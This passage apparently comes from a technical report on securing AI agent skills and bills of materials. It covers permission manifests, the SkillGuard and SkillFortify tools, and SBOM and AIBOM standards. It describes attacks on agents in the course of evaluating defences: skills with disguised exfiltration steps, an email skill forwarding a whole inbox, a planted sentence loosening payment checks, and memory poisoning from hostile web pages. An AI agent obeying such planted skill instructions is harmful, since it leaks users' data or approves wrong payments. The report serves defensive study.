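Even if the files stay the same, someone has to decide what they may do. OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0* adds the permissions field that the Agent Skills format lacks. For the accounts agent's skill, a shortened manifest might read:

```
name: invoice-reconciliation
version: 1.2.0
description: Matches supplier invoices to purchase orders.
author:
  name: example-vendor
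  signing_key: "ed25519:..."
permissions:
  files:
    read: [./invoices, ./purchase-orders]
    write: [./invoices]
    deny_write: [AGENTS.md, MEMORY.md]
  network:
    deny: "*"
  shell: true
  tools: [read_email, request_payment]
requires:
  binaries: [python3]
risk_tier: L2
content_hash: "sha256:..."
signature: "ed25519:..."
```

The full format has these fields:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
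| `name`, `version`, `description`, `platforms` | Identify the skill and the agents it supports |
| `author` | Gives a name, an identity tied to a web domain, and a public key |
| `files` | Lists the paths the skill may read or write, and files it must never change |
| `network` | Lists permitted domains and blocks the rest |
| `shell` | Allows or prohibits system commands |
| `tools` | Lists the agent tools the skill may use |
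| `requires` | Lists the programs and the minimum agent version the skill needs |
| `risk_tier` | Rates the skill from L0 (safe) to L3 (destructive) |
| `scan_status` | Names a scanner and gives the date and result of its scan |
| `content_hash` | Identifies the contents of the complete package |
| `signature` | Protects the manifest against changes |
| `changelog` | Describes each version |

OWASP recommends requiring a name, version, description, permissions, risk tier and content hash, and adding a signature before production use. The `deny_write` line stops a skill from influencing later sessions by editing the files that hold an agent's standing instructions and memory.

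The network field is precise enough to stop `reconcile.py` from sending invoices to an unknown server. The shell field is much less precise, because `shell: true` would allow any command when the skill needs to run only one script. OWASP's example requires two command-line programs but sets `shell` to false, without explaining how the skill would run them.

The author can also write anything in `risk_tier` and `scan_status`. A signature from the author would protect even a false scan result from tampering, so a company should get the result from the scanner's operator or run its own scan.

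A skill may lose some of its protection when it moves between agents. OWASP's *AST10 — Cross-Platform Reuse* describes a scenario in which a destructive skill loses its L3 rating because the new platform has no field for it. OWASP provides a browser tool that compares the original and new manifests and highlights lost restrictions. Even if the manifests match, the restrictions have no effect unless the harness enforces them.

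### Enforcing permissions while the agent runs

SkillGuard, a system built by Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), does this with hooks, which are points where a harness lets other software intervene, for example before a tool call. It can therefore work with different agents without changes to their internal code.

When an agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the permissions in the skill's manifest to the rules for that session. Each permission is set to allow, ask the user, or deny, and may have limits, such as access to only one folder. Before every tool call, SkillGuard translates the tool's name into a standard permission and checks it against the rules. If the user approves an action for the whole session, the original limits still apply.

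System commands need an extra step because one command can do many things. A separate small agent reads the command and any scripts it refers to and lists the permissions they need. SkillGuard checks those permissions too and blocks the command if the analysis fails. This makes the shell permission more precise, but it relies on a language model to read code that may be hostile.

Pan and colleagues first checked whether their list of permissions covered what real skills do. They examined 1,260 skills and found explicit actions on files, networks or other resources in 784 of them. All but one of the 1,408 resources they recorded fitted a category on their list. This shows that the categories are broad enough, but it doesn't show whether they are narrow enough to separate safe actions from dangerous ones.

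They then tested 50 skills with three coding agents. Each skill had two altered versions. One contained an obvious malicious instruction, and the other disguised the instruction as part of the task, for example as a backup step that sent a document to an outside server. The table shows how many attacks succeeded:

| Agent | Disguised: before → with SkillGuard | Obvious: before → with SkillGuard |
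|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 |
| Codex CLI | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 |
| Claude Code | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 |
| All three | 53 → 31 of 150 | 55 → 27 of 150 |

SkillGuard prevented about two in five of the disguised attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and about half of the obvious ones. With SkillGuard, the agents completed 100 of 124 legitimate tasks, down from 108. All of that loss was in Codex CLI, which completed 32 of 41 tasks instead of 40, probably because some manifests lacked permissions the tasks needed. SkillGuard increased token use by an average of 24.7%. Codex CLI took almost twice as long, while Claude Code became faster because it tended to stop after a refusal.

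Pan and colleagues call their results a lower bound because the test automatically approved every declared permission, whereas a real user might refuse some. But the test favoured SkillGuard in one respect, because the researchers wrote each manifest from the safe version of the skill and the attacker couldn't add permissions to it. This is realistic when someone alters a skill after approval, but an attacker who publishes a new skill also writes its manifest and can declare network access there.

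The attacks that got through often used permissions the skill legitimately needed. One made an email skill forward every message in the inbox to an outsider. SkillGuard did not block this because the skill was allowed to send email. Another replaced politically sensitive words in a document that the agent was supposed to edit.

Pan and colleagues suggest restricting network permissions to particular domains, as OWASP's format does. That would stop many leaks to unknown servers but not the forwarded emails, which went through the email service the skill was meant to use. A rule against that attack would have to limit who the skill can email.

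### Proving that a skill stays within its declaration

SkillGuard intervenes while the agent runs. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, presents SkillFortify, which tries to prove before installation that a skill can't exceed its declared permissions. It uses four levels of access:

NONE ⊑ READ ⊑ WRITE ⊑ ADMIN

The symbol ⊑ means "no higher than". READ lets a skill observe something, WRITE also lets it make changes, and ADMIN also lets it change other parties' access. These levels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two elements have a smallest upper bound and a largest lower bound. For any two of these levels, the bounds are the higher and the lower level, respectively.

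SkillFortify assigns each skill an access level for eight resources: the file system, network, environment variables (settings that often hold passwords), shell, other skills, clipboard, browser and databases. It infers these levels from the skill's contents. A web address implies at least READ access to the network, a command that submits data to a website implies WRITE access to it, and a system command implies WRITE access to the shell. If several findings concern the same resource, SkillFortify uses the highest level.

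Suppose invoice-reconciliation declares WRITE access to files and the shell and no network access, but its script submits data to a server:

| Resource | Declared | Inferred | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| File system | WRITE | WRITE | Within the declaration |
| Shell | WRITE | WRITE | Within the declaration |
| Network | NONE | WRITE | Violation |

The soundness theorem covers skills with no violations. For every resource *r* and every possible execution, it guarantees that

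actual access(*r*) ⊑ inferred access(*r*) ⊑ declared access(*r*)

The second relation is easy to check because SkillFortify compares the two lists directly. The first is difficult because it requires SkillFortify never to infer less access than the skill can use. The theorem rules out such underestimates, but SkillFortify may overestimate access, which can cause false alarms.

It rules them out only for the operations that SkillFortify extracts from the skill, such as its commands, web addresses and code blocks. If a script assembles a command from fragments as it runs, or reads a web address from a file, SkillFortify may miss the operation. Bhardwaj treats such cases as outside the theorem, which is logically consistent, but an attacker can choose to write code this way.

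The levels are also coarse. READ access to the file system covers a folder of passwords as well as the invoices folder, and network access has no list of permitted domains. Under SkillFortify's rules, an ordinary request for a web page needs only READ access. A skill could therefore leak a password by putting it in the address it requests, while staying within the levels it declared.

Bhardwaj also describes a runtime sandbox that would check every action against the declared levels. The current version of SkillFortify doesn't include the sandbox, so the corresponding theorem is a specification for future software. SkillFortify can block a skill before installation but doesn't monitor it afterwards.

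### Choosing compatible versions

A skill may need other skills, which may in turn need particular versions of others. SkillFortify turns the choice of versions into a satisfiability problem, the task of determining whether variables can be set to true or false so that a set of logical conditions is met. Each variable stands for one version of one skill and is true if the installer includes that version.

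Suppose a later version of invoice-reconciliation, 1.3.0, needs a second skill called pdf-reader, at version 2.0 or 2.1. Version 2.1 requires network access, which the company prohibits. Let *R* stand for installing invoice-reconciliation 1.3.0, and *P*₂.₀ and *P*₂.₁ for installing the two versions of pdf-reader. The conditions are:

- **The company wants the skill:** *R*
- **The skill needs pdf-reader:** not *R*, or *P*₂.₀, or *P*₂.₁
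- **Only one version may be present:** not *P*₂.₀, or not *P*₂.₁
- **Network access is prohibited:** not *P*₂.₁

The only solution is to install invoice-reconciliation with pdf-reader 2.0. If the company then banned version 2.0 because of a flaw, no solution would remain, and SkillFortify would report which conditions conflict. SkillFortify can also represent a rule that two skills must not be installed together.

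Bhardwaj proves that the conditions have a solution exactly when some installation meets all the requirements, and that any solution gives such an installation. The paper calls this a "secure installation", but it can include a malicious skill if that skill declares only permitted access. Finding compatible package versions is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, but SkillFortify solved synthetic examples with 1,000 skills in a median of 27 milliseconds.

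SkillFortify saves the result in a lockfile with a hash for every skill. It produced identical lockfiles when run twice on each of ten test configurations. But its model identifies a skill only by name and version, with no variable for the registry, so it can't distinguish the private invoice-reconciliation skill from a public one with the same name and version.

SkillFortify also gives skills a trust score based on their provenance, behaviour, community support and history. Bhardwaj proves that additional positive evidence never lowers the score, but this is less reassuring if attackers can manufacture the evidence, as AIR did with GitHub stars. The score falls when nobody updates a skill. With the default settings, it would drop from 0.85 to 0.35 in 90 days, even if the company had carefully reviewed and pinned that version.

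### The 540-skill test

Bhardwaj tested detection on 540 generated skills, half malicious and half harmless. SkillFortify flagged 250 of the 270 malicious skills and none of the harmless ones:

- **Precision:** 250 / 250 = 100%
- **Recall:** 250 / 270 ≈ 92.59%
- **F1:** 2 × 1 × 0.9259 / (1 + 0.9259) ≈ 96.15%

Twelve of the 20 skills that SkillFortify missed relied on misleading names. It caught four of the eight skills whose names resembled those of legitimate ones, and none of the eight that used dependency confusion. It would have needed a list of legitimate names to catch more of them. It also missed three of the 24 prompt-injection attacks.

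The perfect precision is weaker evidence than it appears. Bhardwaj generated the harmless skills to contain no malicious behaviour, whereas real harmless skills often run commands and contact outside services. Even on skills like the generated ones, the actual false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4%. If it were, and 0.16% of skills were malicious (the base rate from *Do Not Mention This to the User*), fewer than one in ten alarms would be correct.

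The test also provides little evidence about the soundness theorem. SkillFortify counted a skill as malicious if the skill had at least one finding of medium or higher severity, and all 250 detections came from matching known suspicious patterns. Bhardwaj derived the patterns and the malicious examples from some of the same incidents, which probably made detection easier.

The paper reports that information-flow analysis, which is meant to follow data from sensitive sources to places where it could leak, flagged no skills that pattern matching had missed. The rule tested looked for encoded data combined with access to an outside network address. Its 44 findings all concerned skills that pattern matching had already flagged, so the total of 250 flagged skills would have been the same without it.

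Bhardwaj expected the rule to catch attacks spread across several innocent-looking operations and claims in the paper's introduction that it did, but the detailed results contradict this. The test contained no malicious skill that only this rule could have caught, so the results don't show that information-flow analysis is useless. The rule gives reviewers a second reason to take an alarm seriously, but its value for detection is unproven.

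### Instructions that a model interprets

SkillFortify's proofs cover a skill's code, configuration and metadata, but not how a model interprets the skill's instructions, which can vary between models and even between runs of the same model. Bhardwaj explicitly excludes attacks in which harmless-looking prose manipulates the model into an unintended action.

This exclusion is serious for the accounts agent, whose skill says to prepare a payment request if the totals agree. An attacker could add a sentence telling the agent to treat any difference below 5% as agreement. The skill would need no new files, commands or network access, so SkillFortify's comparison would find no violation and SkillGuard would allow the payment request. A hash check would catch the change if the attacker made it after the review. If the sentence was already there during the review, only a reviewer who understood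 its effect would object.

Proofs about the harness can still help, because its limits don't depend on how the model interprets the skill. But those limits have to cover the details that matter. For payments, ordinary code in the harness could require the recipient's bank details to match the supplier's record and the amount to match the purchase order, and send any exception to a person.

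## Bills of materials for AI models, data and software

When someone announces a flaw in a software library, the accounts department needs to know that morning whether its agent uses the library. Vetting and permissions control what a skill can do, but they are little help in answering this question. The department needs a list of the agent's components, like the lists that makers of ordinary software have produced for years.

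### From an announced flaw to an affected system

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, including the components inside those components. The name comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists the parts of a product. *The State of SBOM Tools* (Zhao, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for SBOMs with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in the widely used Log4j library. Also in 2021, a US executive order required SBOMs for software sold to the federal government.

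Suppose that the script in invoice-reconciliation uses an invented library called pdf-text, which in turn uses another called unpack. When someone announces a flaw in unpack 1.1, the department can use an SBOM in three steps:

1. **Match the component.** The announcement names the component and the affected versions, and a tool searches the department's SBOMs for them. The search works best with a standard identifier such as a Package URL, which combines a package's registry, name and version in one string.
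2. **Find the affected systems.** The tool follows the recorded dependencies from unpack to pdf-text, then to the script and the agent. Without the list, the department might not know that it has unpack, because nobody there chose to install it.
3. **Establish whether the flaw matters there.** A software producer can publish a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a machine-readable notice of whether a particular flaw affects its product. If the flaw is in a function that the script never uses, the producer can declare the skill unaffected, and the department can deal with more urgent problems first.

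The third step is less reliable for agents. An ordinary program uses only the functions that its code calls, but an agent that is allowed to run commands could write new code that calls the faulty function, since the library is already on the disk. The VEX statement would still be correct for the script but wouldn't cover the agent. A free skill's author may also never publish a statement, in which case the company would have to do the analysis itself.

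### The 2026 minimum elements

The current baseline for these lists is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and 17 partner organisations published on 29 July. It replaces a list that another US agency issued in 2021. The new baseline has 17 fields, ten of them new:

| Subject | Kept from 2021, some with changes | New in 2026 |
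|---|---|---|
| The SBOM itself | Author, timestamp | Author's signature, SBOM version, format name, format version, tool name, tool version, generation context |
| Each component | Producer (formerly supplier), name, version, identifiers, dependency relationship | Hash value, hash algorithm, licence |

The generation context records the stage at which someone made the list. A list made from source code can differ from one made by analysing the finished program.

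CISA and its partners also set out six practices. An SBOM should cover every component at every depth, whereas the 2021 version required only the top level. Each new software version should have its own SBOM, in a machine-readable format. Authors should promptly correct errors and deliver the SBOM to those who need it. They should also mark missing information as either unknown or withheld, because the 2021 version did not distinguish between information a supplier lacks and information it chooses not to share.

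If a bill of materials is complete, a customer can conclude that flaws in unlisted components don't affect them. But neither the list nor a signature on it can prove that it is complete, and CISA leaves accuracy checks outside the minimum elements. Customers with access to the software can use their own analysis tools to look for unlisted components.

The baseline also lets authors leave out files that aren't code. An SBOM for invoice-reconciliation could therefore comply without listing SKILL.md, even though that file determines most of what the agent does with the skill.

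### What an ordinary SBOM misses in an AI system

CISA and its partners apply the baseline to AI software but add no fields for it. A model's behaviour depends heavily on its weights, the numbers set during training. Two models with different weights can behave very differently on identical software, and a list of that software would be the same for both.

Training data is harder still to fit into a bill of materials. The 2026 baseline defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate. A trained model operates without its training data, so an author who followed this definition strictly would leave the data out, even though poisoned data can corrupt the model. The ancestry of a fine-tuned model also matters, because a company that trains an existing model further may pass on the original's defects under a new name.

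Customers of a hosted model send text to the provider's servers and get text back, but never receive the model itself. Zhao and colleagues recount that in 2023 OpenAI temporarily took ChatGPT offline after a bug in redis-py, an open-source library, exposed some users' data to others. An SBOM can describe ordinary software like redis-py, but the fault was in OpenAI's systems, so a complete SBOM of a customer's own software would not have revealed it.

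### The G7's seven clusters

The 2023 reference architecture had proposed a registry of AI bills of materials (AIBOMs), which extend the SBOM to models and data. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a detailed proposal for their contents, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries issued it in collaboration with the European Commission. It supplements the general SBOM elements and groups 50 fields into seven clusters:

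| Cluster | Fields | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with which tool |
| System-level properties | 9 | Components, the flow of data between them, intended application |
| Models | 13 | Identifier, version, hash of the weights, training methods, licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Origin, sensitivity, hash, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, link to a list of hardware |
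| Security properties | 4 | Controls against prompt injection, certifications, link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, uptime and time taken to resolve incidents |

The metadata cluster closely matches the general baseline, and the model and dataset clusters fill most of the gaps described above. A model's description can include its lineage, which lists the models it was fine-tuned or otherwise derived from. The dependency field also covers components derived from others.

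The system-level cluster may be the most useful for an agent. Its data-flow field can record the outside services that a system contacts and the protocols through which agents communicate. The accounts department could use it to record that invoices go from the mailbox to the model provider and payment requests go to another company. The group considered a field for how autonomously a system makes decisions, which would help estimate the damage from a compromise, but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety rules.

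The G7 group describes the list's elements as "not mandatory" and creates no standard or legal requirement. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), an announcement by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, warns that the G7 document is likely to change as AI develops. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that the list could help organisations meet some of their obligations under the EU AI Act, which are binding once they take effect.

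Allan Friedman, who worked on SBOMs in several US government posts, considers the document useful but mislabelled. "These aren't the minimum elements," he told CyberScoop, because the text only lists data that could be useful. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) adds that some fields are too open-ended for consistent use. A hash algorithm takes one word to state, but "security controls" could take a page or a chapter, and software can't easily compare a one-page answer with a chapter-long one.

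The G7 group also concedes that an SBOM for AI isn't enough alone to improve security, and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. This is difficult for the model and dataset clusters, because scanners match software against advisories that name a component and its affected versions. A description of how a provider trained its model contains nothing comparable for a scanner to match.

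### A model and a dataset in two formats

The G7 list specifies no file format. The two main formats are SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, and CycloneDX, which comes from OWASP. Both can describe models and datasets, but they organise the information differently:

| | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Model | AI profile, a set of fields added to the general ones | Component of type `machine-learning-model` |
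| Model's identity | `name`, `packageVersion`, `downloadLocation` | `name`, `version`, `purl` (Package URL) |
| Model's details | `typeOfModel`, `hyperparameter`, `informationAboutTraining`, `limitation` | `modelCard`, with sections on parameters, test results and design considerations |
| Dataset | Dataset profile | Data component |
| Dataset's details | `datasetSize`, `dataCollectionProcess`, `hasSensitivePersonalInformation` | Sources, selection criteria, means of acquisition, preprocessing |

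A model card describes a model's purpose, training and limitations, usually in prose. CycloneDX has structured fields for this information inside the model's component entry.

OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* works through an example entry for Qwen-7B, a language model that anyone can download from the hosting site Hugging Face. The entry lists Alibaba Cloud as manufacturer and Hugging Face as supplier. Its version is a commit hash, which identifies one exact revision of the model's files, and the same hash appears in the Package URL. The guide also allows a branch name as the version, but the files on a branch can change.

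One repository may contain several copies of a model, each compressed for different hardware. CycloneDX can list each copy as a separate component, so a company can record which copy it runs.

The quality of the data matters more than the choice between SPDX and CycloneDX. Organisations often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities. Zhao and colleagues compared 170 tools listed on the two formats' official websites in January 2024. Open-source tools for CycloneDX generally had more active contributors, while SPDX had more open-source tool repositories. Commercial tools supported more uses than open-source ones.

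### Building and checking the open AIBOM standard

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of the AI and Dataset profiles of SPDX, which form an open standard for AI bills of materials (AIBOMs). A working group began meeting in 2021 and had held 82 meetings with 92 participants by May 2024. It considered 103 possible fields, drawn partly from model cards and existing dataset documentation. The Linux Foundation released the profiles in SPDX 3.0 in April 2024. The paper gives a total of 36 new fields, only 11 of them compulsory, but its separate counts of 20 for the AI profile and 18 for the Dataset profile add up to 38.

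The group kept the compulsory part small because early drafts that asked for every detail met resistance, and most organisations didn't have the information. The group also replaced a proposed list of every possible kind of bias with one field for documented biases.

Rajbahadur and colleagues checked the standard in four ways:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Comparison with laws and ethical standards | The fields could represent 13 of 14 items of information examined under the EU AI Act |
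| Comparison with industry uses | They could represent all 46 requirements drawn from eight studies |
| Interviews with ten practitioners outside the group | They covered everything requested except configuration and deployment |
| Trial at a large multinational software company | They covered the company's ethics and legal checklists; automatic collection could fill 40% of fields for outside models |

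The first three checks show that the standard has a place for the information people want, but not that anyone can supply it. Some of the matches with medical-device rules also depend on free-text fields, where an author can put almost anything. The company trial is more informative because it measured how much of the data a buyer could collect, which was less than half for models from outside suppliers.

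Members of the group also did much of the checking. They presented the industry comparison to 12 participants in a separate group that CISA convened and to four in the SPDX working group itself. Participants broadly agreed with the method but hadn't had time to examine every line. The interviews are better evidence of independent demand, since the practitioners named the information they wanted without seeing the proposed fields.

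### Signed claims about a model's history

A model's supplier can write anything in an SPDX or CycloneDX entry. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, propose a Trusted AI Bill of Materials in which the people who make each component sign a claim about it. For a model, the chain of claims runs as follows:

1. The owner of each training dataset records its source, licence and hash, and signs the record.
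2. The developer signs the training code and a list of that code's software dependencies.
3. After training, the developer signs the weights and a configuration record that links them to the data and code used.
4. Whoever deploys the model signs the software that runs it, together with links to the weights and configuration.

If someone swaps the weights after the third step, the hash of the new weights will not match the signed record. The links also help when someone announces a flaw in a training library. The deployed system may not contain that library, so an ordinary SBOM for the system would not list it, but a search of the signed records could find every model trained with the library.

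Signatures are much weaker against poisoned data. If an attacker poisons a dataset before its owner signs it, the poisoned version gets a valid hash. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" does not mean "secure" in their framework, which assumes honest dataset providers and signing authorities. They have not yet designed a way to withdraw trust from a component later found to be compromised.

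For very large datasets, Safronov and colleagues suggest hashing only a sample of the data. If the owner hashes a random 1% of a dataset's blocks and an attacker later alters ten blocks, the chance that the sample includes none of the ten is about 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. Sampling would probably reveal widespread corruption but would usually miss a small, targeted change.

Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards in four uses, such as tracing a flaw to the affected models, and find it better in all of them. They base this on the designs and report no measurements. They also state that SPDX has no dedicated structure for datasets, although SPDX 3.0 has included the Dataset profile since 2024. Signed links between training and deployment still seem worth adding, but they depend on model developers agreeing to sign.

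### Generating entries automatically

Filling in dozens of fields by hand takes time and leads to mistakes. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that produces SPDX 3.0 entries from the records of a machine-learning project. The tool draws mainly on MLflow, a platform where developers log their training runs, and can also collect information from GitHub, Hugging Face and the dataset-hosting site Kaggle.

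AIGen copies structured data, such as training settings and test scores, from these sources. If one source fails, it tries the next. For descriptive fields, a language model summarizes the project's code and documentation. AIGen then checks the finished document against the SPDX format. It logs any missing required fields but doesn't stop, so someone has to read the log and fill them in.

Pepe and colleagues tested AIGen on eight open-source projects with DeepSeek-r1 8B, a small language model that runs locally, so confidential code stays inside the company. They rated 59% of the 124 generated fields "perfect" and 32% "good", with minor omissions. About 11 fields had substantial gaps or errors.

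Results were best for the structured fields. The language model summarised training code accurately when the code was explicit, but it sometimes invented details or lost track of long files. It struggled to describe the documented model's limitations because the project files often didn't mention them. A more capable language model might write better summaries, but it couldn't report tests that nobody had done.

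This test was small, and its setup favoured AIGen. The researchers added MLflow to the projects themselves, so the tool had well-organised records to read, and they appear to have rated the output too. AIGen also works from training records, so it is a tool for a model's developer rather than for the buyer of a hosted model, who has no such records.

### An entry for the accounts agent's model

The table shows a shortened entry for the model that the accounts agent uses. The values are invented, and most of the field names are the G7's. The accounts department is the buyer and writes the entry.

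| Field | Entry | Who can fill it in | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and identifier | example-large | Buyer, from the provider's documentation | Only that the service accepts this name |
| Model version | 2026-08-15 | Buyer, by copying the provider's label | No |
| Model producer | Example AI | Buyer, from the contract | Partly; the provider may have built on another company's model |
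| Model licence | Link to the terms of service | Buyer | Yes |
| Intended application area | Matching supplier invoices | Buyer | Yes, from the buyer's own records |
| System data flow | Mailbox and file store to the provider; payment requests to the second agent | Buyer | Yes, as far as the provider's servers |
| System data usage | Provider promises not to train on invoices | Only the provider | No |
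| Model hash value | Unknown | Only the provider | No |
| Model properties | Number of parameters unknown | Only the provider | No |
| Model training properties | Link to the provider's summary | Only the provider | No |
| Dataset provenance | Unknown | Only the provider, perhaps in part | No |
| Vulnerability referencing | Link to the provider's security notices | Provider publishes, buyer copies | Only that the page exists |

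The buyer can complete about half of these fields, mostly with details of its own use of the model. The provider could complete the rest, but the buyer would have to take those answers on trust. Even a hash wouldn't help much, because the buyer can't compute the hash of a file on someone else's server and so couldn't tell whether the server was running the model that the hash identifies.

The G7 group advises entering "unknown" for the hash when whoever compiles the list has no access to the file. If the provider wrote the entry and chose to omit the hash, CISA's practices would require it to write "withheld" instead. The buyer should therefore ask the provider for its own signed list, which would at least show what the provider is withholding.

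Part of the table would change if the model were downloadable, because the buyer could compute the file's hash, pin that exact file and count the parameters. The buyer still couldn't verify the training data, because nobody can reconstruct a full list of sources from the weights. Rajbahadur and colleagues point out that even the creators of well-known public datasets such as ImageNet haven't fully disclosed where their data came from.

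The version field is probably the weakest point in the accounts agent's bill of materials, because a provider could change the model without changing the label. The buyer could run the same test invoices through the model every day and compare the results. A sudden change would be a reason to question the provider, though steady results wouldn't prove that the model was the same. An auditor with access to the provider's systems could check the model directly, if the contract allowed it.

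### When a list becomes paperwork

Critics can reasonably object that a company could spend a lot of money on bills of materials and never use them. AI models are often poorly documented even where publishers have a standard form to fill in. According to research that Rajbahadur and colleagues cite, more than 60% of the models and 70% of the datasets on Hugging Face lack a complete model card. If the form were extended to 50 fields, publishers could leave even more of them blank.

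Ordinary SBOMs are underused too. Zhao and colleagues report a 2021 Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations, in which 52% were addressing SBOMs in at least a few areas of their business, but only 23% were doing so in nearly all areas or as standard practice. A later study, based on 17 interviews and 65 survey responses, found that practitioners made limited use of SBOM tools, partly because they didn't understand them well and the tools were unreliable or hard to integrate. These figures are several years old, and tools have improved since.

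Friedman and Leiserson support AIBOMs but see a similar danger. They argue that until there is an agreed minimum, some companies will invest too little and others will collect data that does little to reduce risk. Others quoted by CyberScoop questioned how easily organisations could implement the G7 list and whether it adequately covers what happens while a system runs.

The case for bills of materials is strongest when software looks up entries in them automatically. CISA and its partners argue that an organisation with SBOMs can respond to a new flaw much faster than one without. This is plausible, but they give no measurements. Rajbahadur and colleagues cite earlier research in which SBOMs shortened the time to fix flaws, and add that the benefit depends heavily on complete tools and good data. Neither their checks nor the AIGen trial measured whether an AIBOM helped anyone respond to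 an incident.

Leaving things unrecorded also takes up time later. One machine-learning engineer told Rajbahadur and colleagues that his start-up usually put off documentation and that he then spent a lot of time explaining its systems to people. A short list would have saved some of that work, even if no security flaw ever came up.

On this evidence, the paperwork objection is persuasive for long descriptions of hosted models but weak for identifiers, versions, hashes and dependencies. The accounts department should keep these details current for its scripts and libraries, since scanners can match them against new announcements. For the model, it needs the exact version label, a link to the provider's security notices and a contractual right to be told about changes. For the training methods, a link to the provider's documents is enough, because copying the information into dozens of fields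 would not make it easier to verify.

The department can test whether its list works by choosing a library at random and timing how long it takes to find every system that uses it.

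## Bills of materials for whole agents

An agent bill of materials lists everything that shapes an agent's behaviour, including prompts, skills, tool servers, memory and permissions. It is meant to reveal dangerous changes that a list of software and models would not show. For example, someone could edit the accounts agent's system prompt so that the agent no longer asks a person before sending email, without changing any library or the model's version label.

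### What an agent adds to the list

The accounts department already has entries for its model, the script `reconcile.py` and the script's libraries. A bill for the whole agent would add these:

| Component | What to record | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hash of the approved text, and who approved it | Someone edits a sentence |
| Skill | invoice-reconciliation 1.2.0, its registry, publisher and folder hash | The publisher or an intruder replaces a file |
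| MCP servers for email and files | Operator, address, tools and their descriptions | The operator adds a tool or rewords a description |
| Memory | Where it is stored, what can write to it, how long entries last | The agent saves something during a task |
| Permissions and credentials | What each credential opens, and which actions need approval | An administrator widens an access token |
| Link to the second agent | Operator, agent card, types of request | The partner replaces its model |

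None of these changes requires a new version of the agent's software. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) uses the term "agentic authority drift" for changes in what an agent is able or allowed to do while its model, code and dependencies appear the same.

MCP servers are harder to describe than libraries. As Bhardwaj points out, a server declares the format of its tools' inputs and outputs but not what access it needs, so a server advertised for searching files might also run commands. A tool called MCPShield stores hashes of server configurations in a lockfile to detect changes to them, but an outside operator can still change a server's code without changing its configuration.

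Memory is the hardest entry to keep accurate because the agent writes to it during ordinary work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a hostile document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. Across 116 papers, the survey found no benchmark for attacks that develop across sessions, and no published defence against such attacks when they come through the wider ecosystem of tools and suppliers. Chu classified the papers alone, and a second reader might have classified some of them as filling these gaps.

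### Two machine-readable inventories

Chu's survey comes with a schema for an agent bill of materials, a validator that checks documents against it, and 12 unit tests. A developer can therefore write a bill and check its form with software. But neither the validator nor the tests can show whether the bill's entries are true or whether it would help anyone during an incident.

SkillFortify, which checks skills against their declared permissions, also produces an inventory that Bhardwaj calls an Agent Skill Bill of Materials. The inventory uses the CycloneDX format, so companies can load it into software they already use for ordinary bills of materials. SkillFortify's lockfile holds further details for each skill, including version constraints, a trust score and the result of the analysis.

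This inventory covers only skills, so the department would still have to record the system prompt, memory and credentials elsewhere. SkillFortify's detection tests provide little evidence that the inventory would speed up a response.

### What the agent is allowed to do

AgentRiskBOM starts from what the agent can do. Its ten groups of fields cover the agent's identity, model, prompts, tools, memory and data, orchestration (such as step limits and sandboxing), autonomy, links to other agents, logging, and the origin of the bill itself. For software packages and model training, it refers to existing bills of materials.

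Each agent gets an autonomy level, and each of its tools gets a risk tier. Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in this format, and seven of them combined high autonomy with at least one high-risk tool. A separate score out of 100 also reflects factors such as data sensitivity and missing approval steps. Only AutoGPT, with 71 points, fell in the "High" band. A second formula ranked the agents in a fairly similar order (correlation 0.73) but gave the same risk label in only 46% of cases. The score may therefore help a security team decide which agent to review first, but the labels depend too much on the formula to serve as a pass-fail test.

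Dutta and Moharir also compared AgentRiskBOM with three existing types of bill on 16 features. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, and none of the others scored more than 2. The researchers chose the features themselves, and all three existing types scored zero on 13 of them. They also found that AgentRiskBOM makes 100% of the applicable risk categories visible, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary SBOM. This result also depends on their own criteria, because they counted a category as visible if the format had the fields they considered necessary to notice it. The comparison shows that ordinary bills lack a place for approval rules or credential scope, but no reviewers took part, so it can't show that people would notice more risks with AgentRiskBOM.

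In another test, the researchers made 33 changes to the agents' bills, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging. Their software found all 33 and named each type correctly, which is unsurprising because it compared structured fields in two files. A company could use the same comparison to stop a release until someone approves the change, if whoever changes the agent also updates the bill.

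The scores for incident reconstruction are the most useful results for an investigator. They combine logging, tamper protection, how long logs are kept, control of prompt changes, hashes of tool descriptions, and provenance. Coding agents did best, averaging only 34.6 out of 100, while agents that retrieve documents averaged 21.0. Companies can add logging that an open-source project lacks, and these scores suggest that many would need to.

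### Joining components to events

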